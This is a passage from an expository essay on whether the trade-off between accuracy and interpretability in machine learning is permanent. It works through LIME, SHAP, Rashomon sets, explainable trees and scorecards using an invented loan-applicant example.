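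A cleverer method would avoid the bad cut in this example, so 3.83 is a limitation of random cutting. But Gupta and colleagues built datasets on which *every* threshold tree does badly. They put customers one step away from a central point, one in each column, and arranged the other centres so that any cut separating them from the central point also separates a customer from it. On these datasets, even the best tree is worse than the best grouping by a factor of at least about ln *k*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* is the number of groups. For ten groups ln *k* is 2.3, but the proof ignores smaller terms that matter when *k* is small, so it doesn't establish the exact factor for ten groups.

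Only part of the original bound on the accuracy loss turned out to be permanent. When Dasgupta and colleagues posed the problem in 2020, they could only guarantee a loss at most proportional to *k*. *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) reduced this bound to roughly log *k* times log log *k*, and the 2023 result reduced it to about ln *k*. Most of the 2020 bound therefore came from the methods and proofs available then. The bound can't fall any further, except in the smaller terms, because some datasets force a loss of about ln *k*.

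But that permanent part applies only to the worst possible data, and Gupta and colleagues remark that practical datasets often do have good explainable groupings. The price of explainability also measures how loose the groups are, not how often a prediction is wrong. And small changes to the rules can change the price a lot. In k-means, a popular variant that squares the distances, the price is much higher and grows at least in proportion to *k*. But if the tree can have slightly more than *k* leaves, say 10 percent more, the guaranteed price grows only with powers of logarithms, according to a result by Makarychev and Shan that Gupta and colleagues cite.

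### One sentence or 1,024 leaves

A theorem about the limits of decision trees constrains us only as long as we choose to use decision trees. Such a theorem might concern a task with ten yes-or-no facts, where the right answer is "yes" when an odd number of the facts are true (the parity of ten bits). Changing any one fact changes the answer, so a decision tree must check all ten. Each check doubles the number of branches, so the tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

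A smaller tree is much less accurate. Suppose the lender stops after nine questions, so the tree has 512 leaves. Each leaf covers two cases that differ only in the tenth fact, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". If all cases are equally common, the tree is right half the time, the same as guessing. Anyone who considered only trees of modest size interpretable would find an accuracy gap of 50 points and could prove that no algorithm would ever close it.

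The rule still fits in one English sentence, "say 'yes' if an odd number of the facts are true", and a child could apply it. The gap disappears if the list of acceptable models includes "count the true facts and check whether the total is odd". Dziugaite and colleagues allow for this by treating *H* as a set of ways to write models down, so people may judge one way of writing a classifier readable and another unreadable.

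The vocabulary needs some limit, or the problem becomes trivial. The lender could define "risky" as "whatever at least 251 of our 500 trees call a defaulter" and announce that it refuses risky applicants. That is also one sentence, but the applicant can't apply it to her own file. A sensible test is whether the intended audience could carry out the operations in the description. People can count and tell whether a number is odd, so a description that uses only those operations passes. By that test, a proof that the trade-off is permanent for small trees or short points scores doesn't prove that it is permanent for explainability in general, and may just be a reason to look for a better vocabulary.

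### Patterns with no short description

New vocabulary can't give the rule for every task a short description. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible cases. A rule assigns a "yes" or a "no" to each case, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. The number of strings of up to 200 characters in a 30-character alphabet, including nonsense, has only 296 digits. So fewer than one rule in a trillion can have an exact description of that length. A new language has the same number of strings to use, so it can shorten the descriptions of some rules only by using strings that could have described others.

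For most conceivable tasks, exact accuracy and brevity are permanently incompatible. This is less worrying than it sounds, because nearly all of those tasks follow rules with no pattern. A person or a random forest given the answers to 1,000 of the 1,024 cases would have no basis for predicting the other 24. Machine learning works only where there is some regularity to find. Whether the trade-off is permanent in practice therefore depends on how many real tasks have patterns regular enough for an opaque model to learn but too intricate for a short description. Goodman and Flaxman assumed that such tasks are common. Counting can't settle this, because real tasks aren't a random sample of conceivable ones, so researchers have to compare models on real data.

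Even where the data do create a gap in accuracy between simple and complicated models, the gap is specific to one table, and adding a column can close it. Doctors diagnosing a disease from fifty vague symptoms may need a very complicated model to do it well. If someone then invents a blood test that detects the disease directly, they need only check the result. Adding columns can also create or widen a gap, as the lender's record of applicants' pauses might.

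Interpretable models have better prospects on tasks where luck plays a large part. Some borrowers default because they lose a job the following year, which no model can predict from today's credit file. This limits the accuracy of interpretable and opaque models alike, so an opaque model may be only slightly more accurate.

### How much a person can take in

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that the trade-off is permanent because people can take in only so much information. Researchers have repeatedly found, in several settings, that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of an explanation. This limits how much an explanation can contain. The limit stays roughly fixed while models keep growing, so explanations have to leave out more and more. In a 100-word explanation of a model with a million parameters (the numbers an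 algorithm adjusts in training), there are 10,000 parameters for every word, and with a billion parameters there are 10 million. Pictures can carry more than text, but Sarkar thinks this helps only a little.

People can't inspect the training data either. Sarkar calculates that a team of fifty would need nearly 300 working days to check the labels on ImageNet's 14 million images at 30 seconds each. A thousand people working eight hours a day would need almost four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He compares explaining a model without knowing its data to explaining a river's course from the movement of the water while ignoring the valley.

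The ceiling is real, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of what an explanation leaves out. If the lender grew 5,000 trees instead of 500, its model would have ten times as many parts and probably make almost the same predictions. The extra parts would be mostly repetition, which an explanation can omit without losing anything. Sarkar himself mentions the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a large neural network often contains a much smaller one that could perform as well if trained alone. He also points out that engineers describe how water flows without tracking its particles, and that "my bus was cancelled" is a good explanation for being late to work, although it leaves out everything that happened in the employee's brain.

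These examples suggest that the right concepts can express a lot briefly, as the word "odd" does for parity. The limit on how much people can take in may be permanent even as the amount they can understand within it keeps growing. But nobody has shown that suitable concepts exist for every accurate model, and Sarkar's doubts are more convincing on that point. He expects that for "brain-scale" models, which are about as complex as human behaviour, some predictions will have satisfactory explanations and others won't. This claim is about explaining opaque models after training, so it leaves open whether someone could build an equally accurate model that needs no such explanation. Sarkar also thinks it is "not at all clear" that Rudin's approach of designing models to be interpretable is always possible, but he gives no examples of tasks where it has failed.

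### When finding or using the model costs too much

Even if an accurate and readable model exists, finding it may take too much computing time. Suppose the right rule for the lender is "refuse if A and B, or if C and D, or if E and F", where each letter is a fact in the credit file. People can easily follow such a rule. But Dziugaite and colleagues report that, as the number of columns grows, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn rules of this form and write them in the same form, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

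The task becomes manageable if the lender accepts a different way of writing the rule. It is equivalent to a list of eight conditions that must all hold: "A or C or E", "A or C or F", and so on through every combination that takes one fact from each part. If each part had five facts, there would be 125 conditions. The algorithm can start with every possible condition and delete each one that fails for some applicant the rule should refuse. With 23 yes-or-no facts, counting each fact and its opposite, it starts with 46 × 46 × 46 = 97,336 conditions. A computer can handle that easily, but the remaining list may be far too long to read. This method can also need much more training data, because the number of possible conditions grows with the cube of the number of facts. In this case, requiring a readable rule does not reduce accuracy in principle, since the short form can express the right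 rule exactly, but it increases the time needed to find that rule.

The clustering trees have a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues proved, assuming another standard conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can always find a tree within a factor of about (ln *k*)/2 of the best one. A lender's data might have an excellent readable grouping that the lender never finds. This supports Rudin's objection to Breiman, but it also means that, for some problems, people may never find a good model however long they look. However, both results concern the hardest cases, and a table with 23 columns may be small enough for a computer to search thoroughly.

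Other costs arise after someone has found the model. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) lists seven costs of explanation, of which lost accuracy is only one. Companies also have to design the explanations and store records of individual decisions. They may give away trade secrets, help people to game the system, bind themselves to reasons they gave in the past, or take longer to bring a product to market. Building an interpretable model may also require more skilled labour. Sarkar adds that explanations use computing power, which cloud customers pay for by usage, and he expects most customers to prefer a cheaper or better-performing model to a more explainable one. These costs depend on prices and on what is at stake. Beaudouin and colleagues think explanations bring little benefit for music recommendations but a great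 deal for image recognition in a self-driving car, where they could help to find the cause of a crash.

Beaudouin and colleagues nevertheless expect the trade-off to become "less acute" because of hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with rules and concepts that people have written down. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, the longer version of their paper, gives several examples. A programmer can write the rule that a robot mustn't get "too close" to a person and let the algorithm learn from examples what distance is too close. Developers can build the fact that the spleen lies below the heart into a network that analyzes medical scans. Experts can also approve a large collection of rules in advance, so that the system learns only which of them to use in a given situation and every action comes from a rule that people have already read.

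If hybrids work, they weaken the claim that a theorem makes the trade-off permanent, because they add new kinds of model to the list of acceptable ones. They also weaken the claim that cost makes it permanent. Beaudouin and colleagues expect safety certification to require explanations, which would give companies a reason to pay for them. But they give no accuracy figures for any of the hybrids, so this is a forecast. They also predict that explainability "will become part of performance". That could happen without any change in accuracy, if customers started to count clear explanations as part of what a good system provides.

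Sarkar thinks no current approach can "definitively" win the race against complexity. His forecast conflicts less than it seems to with that of Beaudouin and colleagues, because he is mainly concerned with what people can understand about ever-larger models, whereas they are thinking of systems that engineers design to be explained. A hospital might get a readable diagnostic model as accurate as any other in the same year that a company releases a language model nobody can explain.

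## Explaining an opaque model after it is trained

The lender can keep its 500 trees, and their accuracy, and attach an explanation to each decision. A reader of Edwards and Veale might hope that the trade-off is temporary, and that hope depends mostly on this option. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) likewise presented its explanation tool, SHAP, as a response to the "tension between accuracy and interpretability". But the lender also needs to know how much of the trees' behaviour such an explanation conveys and how often it is false.

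### LIME, step by step

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works on any model that someone can query. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it to explain one prediction at a time, in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some of its facts switched off.
2. Run every copy through the opaque model and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
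4. Fit a short weighted sum to the recorded outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count for more.

Formally, LIME looks for the explanation

ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*).

Here *x* is the case, *f* is the opaque model, and *G* is the set of candidate explanations *g*. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*. It is the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all the copies *z*, where π(*z*) is the copy's weight. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit of *K* facts, so the penalty is zero for a formula within the limit and infinite for any other. They headed this part "Fidelity-Interpretability Trade-off", since a lower limit makes the formula easier to read but usually a worse imitation.

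Take the applicant whom 340 of the 500 trees classed as a defaulter, and consider only her old late payment and her high card balances. Suppose the trees vote as follows when the lender switches these facts off and leaves the rest of her file alone (the numbers are invented):

| Version of her file | Trees voting "default" | Weight | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment and high balances | 340 | 1 | 320 |
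| Late payment only | 130 | 0.5 | 170 |
| High balances only | 90 | 0.5 | 130 |
| Neither | 60 | 0.25 | −20 |

The weight halves with each fact that changes. The best-fitting sum is then

votes = −20 + 190 (if late payment) + 150 (if high balances).

The lender would tell her that the late payment weighed most and the balances next. That is a fair summary, but the formula is wrong about all four files, and for the last it gives a negative number of votes. Alone, the late payment adds 70 votes and the high balances add 30, but the trees add 280 when both are present, which a plain sum can't express. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation of this form when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested estimating the mismatch from the copies and showing it to the user.

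The weights also depend on a setting that somebody has to choose. If all four files counted equally, the coefficient on the late payment would be 160. If the lender gave almost all the weight to the nearest files, the coefficient would approach 250. A full credit file has too many possible copies to try them all, so LIME draws a sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results, though Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to it.

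To test LIME's fidelity, Ribeiro and colleagues needed to know which features each model relied on, so they used small decision trees and logistic regressions that relied on at most ten features per prediction. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those features. This is encouraging, but people could have understood these models without LIME.

An explanation can expose a defect in an opaque model without being a complete or exact account of it. One classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on test data, but only 57.3 percent on newly collected web pages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, almost always under "Atheism". After people removed many of the misleading words, a retrained version scored lower on the original test, at 88.6 percent, but higher on the new pages,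 at 69 percent.

### Shapley values for the same applicant

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average amount they add to the payoff.

For the applicant, the "players" are her two facts and the payoff is the rise from 60 votes to 340. If the late payment comes first, it adds 70 votes and the balances then add 210. If the balances come first, they add 30 and the late payment then adds 250. Averaging over the two orders gives the late payment (70 + 250) / 2 = 160 votes and the balances (210 + 30) / 2 = 120, which sum to the full rise of 280.

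Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the credits must add up to the model's output, a fact that matches the reference case must get no credit, and a fact's credit must not fall if a new model gives it at least as large a contribution in every combination. The theorem assumes a rule for the model's output when a fact is "missing" but doesn't supply one, and this gap matters in practice. The example used a reference applicant with neither problem, but analysts more often average over other people's values for the missing fact. They commonly draw those values either from everybody or only from people who resemble the applicant in the remaining facts.

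The choice can determine whether a fact gets any credit. Suppose another model gives 300 votes to anyone with a late payment and 100 to everyone else, and does not use whether they rent. Half of applicants rent, and half of the renters have a late payment, compared with a tenth of the others. For a renter with a late payment, drawing from everybody gives the late payment 140 votes and renting none. Drawing from similar people gives the late payment 120 and renting 20, because knowing that someone rents raises the expected number of votes. The second answer describes the pattern of predictions correctly, but an applicant would probably take it to mean that the model penalised her for renting.

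Even with the missing facts settled, Shapley values don't answer the question the refused applicant is most likely to ask, which is what she could change to be approved. They attribute 120 votes to her balances, but paying the balances down would remove 210 votes and get her the loan.

### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin objects to all such tools on the grounds that "explanations must be wrong", since an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, she argues, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

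The second half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because the lender can run both the formula and the trees on every applicant and withhold the explanation whenever the two give different decisions. No applicant then has to receive an explanation that contradicts the lender's decision, though some, quite possibly those with unusual files, will receive none.

The lender can't tell this way whether a formula gives the right decision for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in her data. The simple model could then match the scores well and still misdescribe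 how COMPAS calculates them, as in the renting example. She would call such models "summaries of predictions", which seems a better name than "explanations" for much of what these tools produce.

The first half of the dilemma applies only to explanations meant to imitate the model everywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation should match the model near the case in question, and that may be enough for one person's decision. For example, a lender could tell an applicant, "If your balances had been below half of your limit, 130 trees would have voted 'default' instead of 340, and we would have lent to you." The lender can check this statement by running the trees once, and it is exactly true even though it couldn't replace the trees. An explanation can therefore be correct if its scope is very limited.

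The statement holds only for a limited range of cases. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a three-way trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how accurate it is, and how large a range of cases it covers. They compare local explanations to Newtonian physics, which engineers use safely because they know where it breaks down, whereas a loan applicant doesn't know where a local explanation does. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that however well a simple explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple explanation for the whole range. For LIME's formula, that other neighbourhood could be as close as the applicant with neither problem and minus 20 votes.

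### Six methods, different answers

Explanation tools can give different reasons for the same decision, so users may worry about which is correct. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 of them had often seen the tools disagree. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

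Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement. They applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes) to models trained on four datasets. Two were tables, one with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and the other with twenty for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. The other two contained news articles and photographs. They checked whether the methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. They didn't compare the raw numbers, because those mean different things in different methods. In the lender's example, LIME gives 190 and 150 where Shapley values give 160 and 120, but both rank the late payment first.

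For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders, with a correlation below zero. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, perhaps because it has more features to rank. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME's and SHAP's rankings of whole patches had a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods' rankings of single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

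Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things, as LIME and Shapley values did for the applicant. But users need a reason to choose one, and few seem to have it. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A lender with six tools could also pick whichever reason is least embarrassing, and the applicant would have no way to tell.

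*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that its explainers agree more. That would spare users some confusion, but two explainers can agree and both be misleading. The new training also changes the model, so the lender can no longer assume that its accuracy is unaffected.

### Limits that better tools can't remove

Some of these failures are provable. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties that people usually consider desirable. A method is *complete* if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output for a reference group. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of one-variable curves, each feature's credit depends only on that feature's curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients,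 one of the gradient methods that Krishna and colleagues tested.

Suppose a model uses only income. It gives 300 votes for "default" to an applicant who earns 40,000, and an average of 200 across all applicants, so completeness fixes the credit for her income at 100. She asks whether earning 1,000 more would help. Her votes would fall to 280 in one possible model and rise to 320 in another. Both models can still average 200 votes, because their votes at other incomes can differ to compensate. The credit is 100 in both, so she can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

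Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens for any such method when the feature can take many values and the models are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. Suppose a rule based on the credits has a probability of at least *s* of recognising any model in which more income helps. Then for some model in which more income hurts, the rule has a probability of at most 1 − *s* of being right, so tossing a suitably weighted coin would do as well.

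This is a worst-case result, and a trained model may be easier to explain. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, took 20 test cases for each network, and changed the features slightly to measure the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether a feature should go up or down and at identifying which features mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

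They recommend deciding what the user wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. The lender would lower the applicant's balances in a copy of her file and count the votes. LIME already collects these outputs in its second step, but it then reduces them to a formula that does not preserve them all. In the formula, paying down her balances removes 150 votes, but the recorded outputs show 210.

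Crediting groups of features can also improve fidelity. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that credits for single features can fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that credits for groups can succeed. In the applicant's case, an explanation could start from 60 votes and credit the late payment with 70, the balances with 30 and the pair with a further 180. These add up to 340, and the same four numbers reproduce the votes for all four versions of her file. But 23 facts form 253 pairs and millions of larger groups. If the trees use many of these groups, Rudin's dilemma applies again, because a faithful account becomes as hard to follow as the trees.

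Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) think the obstacle to explaining opaque models is fundamental, not just a lack of the right tools so far. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, they conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every case must already be simple.

To prove a first version of this claim, Günther and colleagues imagine a user who knows what kind of model the lender has and what it predicted for her. Many models are consistent with what she knows. An explanation is *informative* if it leaves her with a less complex set of possible models, where complexity means how well some model in the set could fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. Gradients and counterfactuals, such as the statement about paying down balances, are uninformative about smooth functions in general. Günther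 and colleagues doubt that such explanations, in their current form, could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation.

Their standard is demanding, since an applicant who learns that lower balances would have got her the loan has learned something valuable, even if she knows nothing about how the trees treat anyone else. A model can also be simple in the sense they require without being readable. SHAP becomes informative if the trees are shallow, and counterfactuals do if the model's output can't change faster than some fixed rate. A model with 10,000 weights could meet the second condition and still be impossible to follow. The lender could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant's file. So people may be able to usefully explain some models they can't read, if limiting how fast the output changes doesn't make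 those models less accurate.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

We can measure what an explanation conveys more directly by trying to predict with it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) did this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, which began as Selbæk's bachelor thesis. For SHAP, they computed the credits for many training cases. For each feature, they then sorted the cases into bins by the feature's value and averaged its credits in each bin to get a curve. To predict a new case, they read off the height of every curve and added the heights, fitting only the overall level.

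They used 13 real datasets, along with nine artificial designs to test their theory. In eight of the real ones the outcome was a yes or a no, including heart disease, diabetes, spam and good wine. The other five had numerical outcomes, such as the strength of concrete. On each they trained four kinds of opaque model: random forests, another type of tree ensemble, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated everything over 20 random splits into training and test data. For the yes-or-no outcomes, the average AUCs were:

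| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Curves rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Curves rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The additive model is a sum of one-variable curves, so people can read it. Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The readable model was less accurate than the opaque ones, and the SHAP curves carried nearly as much information about the outcome as the readable model did. A company could therefore keep the extra accuracy and still show people almost everything the readable model would have shown them. They add that the results don't settle the dispute, which also depends on whether people can audit, contest or change a decision, and a fidelity score doesn't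 measure that. The score also doesn't show whether anyone would understand the curves.

The result may be less favourable to the opaque models than it appears. A similar AUC doesn't mean that the SHAP curves describe the opaque models accurately. Across all 13 datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80 percent of the variation in those models' outputs, and LIME's curves reproduced 54 percent. The gap of 0.017 is also rough, because it compares an average of four opaque models with a single readable one that allows no combinations of features, and the published error margins ignore most of the variation between datasets.

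Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque models' remaining advantage to interactions, meaning combinations of features like the applicant's 180 extra votes. No sum of separate curves can convey these interactions, so the SHAP curves omit what made the opaque model worth keeping. This omission matters more than the size of the gap. Selbæk and Hammer note that when features are independent, explaining a complex model with separate curves loses the same information as fitting an additive model.

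For anyone who wants to know how the model works, post-hoc explanation moves the trade-off from accuracy to fidelity. On these datasets, a company that chose the additive model could show people the whole calculation, but it would order about 17 fewer of every 1,000 positive-negative pairs correctly than if it chose an opaque model. With the opaque model, it could give only a partial account of how the predictions were made. Better tools could make that account more faithful by including the combinations, but this would also make it harder to read. The trade-off disappears for narrow questions that the company can answer by running the model again. For example, the company can truthfully tell the refused applicant that lower balances would have got her the loan, without giving up any accuracy.

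## Interpretable models on tables of named features

If a model that people can read predicted as well as the lender's 500 trees, the lender would have nothing to explain after the fact. Rudin thinks this is usually the case with data like the lender's. She calls a myth only the idea that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She expects little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models when the data are "structured, with a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features", meaning a table with columns a person would recognise, such as the number of late payments. She also assumes that analysts prepare the data properly and go back to fix them when the results look odd. On such data, she writes, deep networks, random forests and boosted trees (sums of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it) often do no better than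 logistic regression or a short list of rules.

One table with a large accuracy gap wouldn't refute this claim. Rudin allows that some field may need a black box for high-stakes decisions, but says she hasn't met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. What matters to the lender is the word "often" in the claim, which needs either a theory or many comparisons to support it.

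Her view grew out of a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using electrical records that went back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from showing logistic regressions to the power engineers, whose comments exposed mistakes in the data, so interpretability made the predictions in this project more accurate. This is a good reason to build an interpretable model, but not always to use it for the final predictions. The lender could use a points score to clean its data, then train its trees on the corrected data.

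### Why many good models might include a simple one

Rudin's theory is about the Rashomon set, the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Let *F* be a class of models, *L*(*f*) the share of training rows that model *f* gets wrong, and *f*\* the model in *F* with the lowest *L*. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

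*R*(θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }.

If the lender's best model misclassifies 26 percent of applicants and θ is one point, the set contains every model that misclassifies 27 percent or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of *F* that belongs to the set.

Noise in the outcomes brings more models within the margin. Suppose a complicated rule decides exactly who defaults, and an opaque model has learned it perfectly. A points score captures most of the rule but is wrong about 5 percent of applicants. Then chance reverses the outcome for a random 30 percent of applicants, because some lose a job and others inherit money. The opaque model is now wrong about those 30 percent. The points score is wrong about 5 percent of the applicants whose outcomes stayed the same and 95 percent of the others, or 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 95 = 32 percent of the total. The gap has fallen from 5 percentage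 points to 2. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the score was outside the Rashomon set before the noise and is inside it afterwards. Credit data may well be this noisy, given that the best entries in the FICO competition were still wrong about a quarter of applicants. But a bank with a million customers might still care about the remaining 2 percentage points.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), which Rudin co-wrote, reaches the same conclusion in more steps. Noise makes the labels vary more, so a flexible model that fits its training rows does badly on new ones. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. In that class, a larger fraction of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. For ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum and penalises large weights, the paper proves directly that noise raises this fraction, the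 Rashomon ratio, but the proof covers noise in the feature columns rather than in the labels.

The next step is to show that a large set contains a simple model. Rudin gives the example of a curve with many bends. If every curve within a certain distance of it is also accurate, some of those curves will probably have fewer bends. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves versions of this claim under stated assumptions. appliedAI Institute's seminar slides, *An accuracy-interpretability tradeoff*, summarise the assumptions as requiring the Rashomon set to be "wide enough" and the simple models to be "dense enough" inside it. Roughly, every accurate complicated model must have a simple model close to it, and the set must be wide enough to include that simple model.

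The density condition comes close to assuming what the lender wants to find out, which is whether some points score lies close to its 500 trees. The Rashomon ratio doesn't settle this either, because it compares models only with the best in their own class. Thousands of points scores could be about equally accurate and all be much less accurate than the forest. In the theorems, a "simpler" model is one from a smaller class, and people may still be unable to read it.

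In 2018 Rudin made the argument tentatively, writing that she "suspects" large Rashomon sets are common and that they "probably" contain interpretable models. By 2025 she was writing that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" Breiman's dilemma, but the mathematics better supports her earlier wording.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests an easy test for the lender, which is to run several very different algorithms on the same table. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is more likely to be large, and it is worth looking for a model that people can read. This rule of thumb comes from a correlation across datasets, so it can fail on any one of them.

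Rudin and her colleagues accept in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that the argument does not hold without noise, because a trade-off remains when a complicated function determines every outcome exactly. Imitating a trained model is such a case, since the lender's 500 trees always give the same answer for the same file. That would explain why a short formula can imitate the trees poorly even though a points score of the same length, trained on real defaults, predicts defaults almost as well as the trees do.

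### The Fat Scorecard

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), published a reply to Breiman's essay in 2001. He had found that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed the same on test data. He tried to capture combinations of characteristics by adding small adjustments for overlapping groups of customers, but nothing he tried beat the single scorecard, which he started calling the Fat Scorecard. It also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception. In 2025, Rudin replied that it is "the norm", and that Hoadley saw what her theory would predict twenty years later.

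Hoadley's evidence is better than most in one respect, because he was trying to beat the readable model and failed. But he worked for a company that sold scorecards, he described only one dataset, and a neural network from around 2000 was a weak baseline. A scorecard with 30 characteristics is also much longer than four lines. An applicant could check every line of it but might not be able to keep it all in mind at once.

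Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he compared extremes. His simple models were weighted sums and unoptimised trees, and his complex ones were forests. A weighted sum must give each extra year of age the same effect, whereas the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Neither camp of statisticians was working on models between these extremes. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Two types of simple model matter most in the comparisons with opaque models.

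### Sums of curves

An additive model gives each column its own curve and adds up the readings:

score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where β₀ is a starting level and each *f* can bend as the data require. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves with boosted trees. It starts with every curve flat. It then takes one column at a time, fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using that column alone, and adds a fraction of the result to the column's curve. After many rounds each curve is the sum of a great many small steps. Nobody needs to read the trees, because the finished curve contains everything they do.

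For the applicant with one old late payment, the readings might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Column | Her value | Reading from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | – | −2.2 |
| Worst late payment | 60 days | +1.5 |
| Card balances | 70% of limit | +0.9 |
| Oldest account | 9 years | −0.2 |
| Recent inquiries | 1 | +0.1 |

The total is 0.1. The model turns a total *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), which gives a 52 percent chance of default. If she paid her balances down to 40 percent of the limit and the curve's value there were −0.3, the total would fall to −1.1 and the chance of default to 25 percent.

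A sum of separate curves can't express the extra risk that the lender's trees captured when a late payment and high balances occurred together. To include such effects, an EBM can add a few terms that each depend on two columns, which people can view as coloured maps. These terms make the model more accurate but harder to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the maps produced by EBMs and similar methods are so irregular that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against her knowledge of the field. He restricts each map to a single smooth hill, and reports that on six benchmarks the resulting model is as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with them. If he is right about the maps, some of the accuracy that people credit to interpretable models comes from terms that practitioners can't interpret.

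### Trees that a computer has searched for

An optimal sparse tree is an ordinary decision tree that an algorithm has chosen by searching the possible trees for the one with the lowest value of

share of training rows misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

The penalty λ sets how much each additional leaf must improve the tree's accuracy. If λ is 0.01, the tree gets another leaf only when this corrects the predictions for at least 1 percent of the rows.

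Breiman's CART builds a decision tree one question at a time, choosing whichever helps most immediately. Suppose loan applicants default only when exactly one of two facts is true of them, and splitting them by either fact alone gives two groups that each have a 50% default rate. Neither fact seems useful as a first question, so CART may start with an irrelevant column and need a large tree to fit a pattern that a tree with four leaves could fit perfectly.

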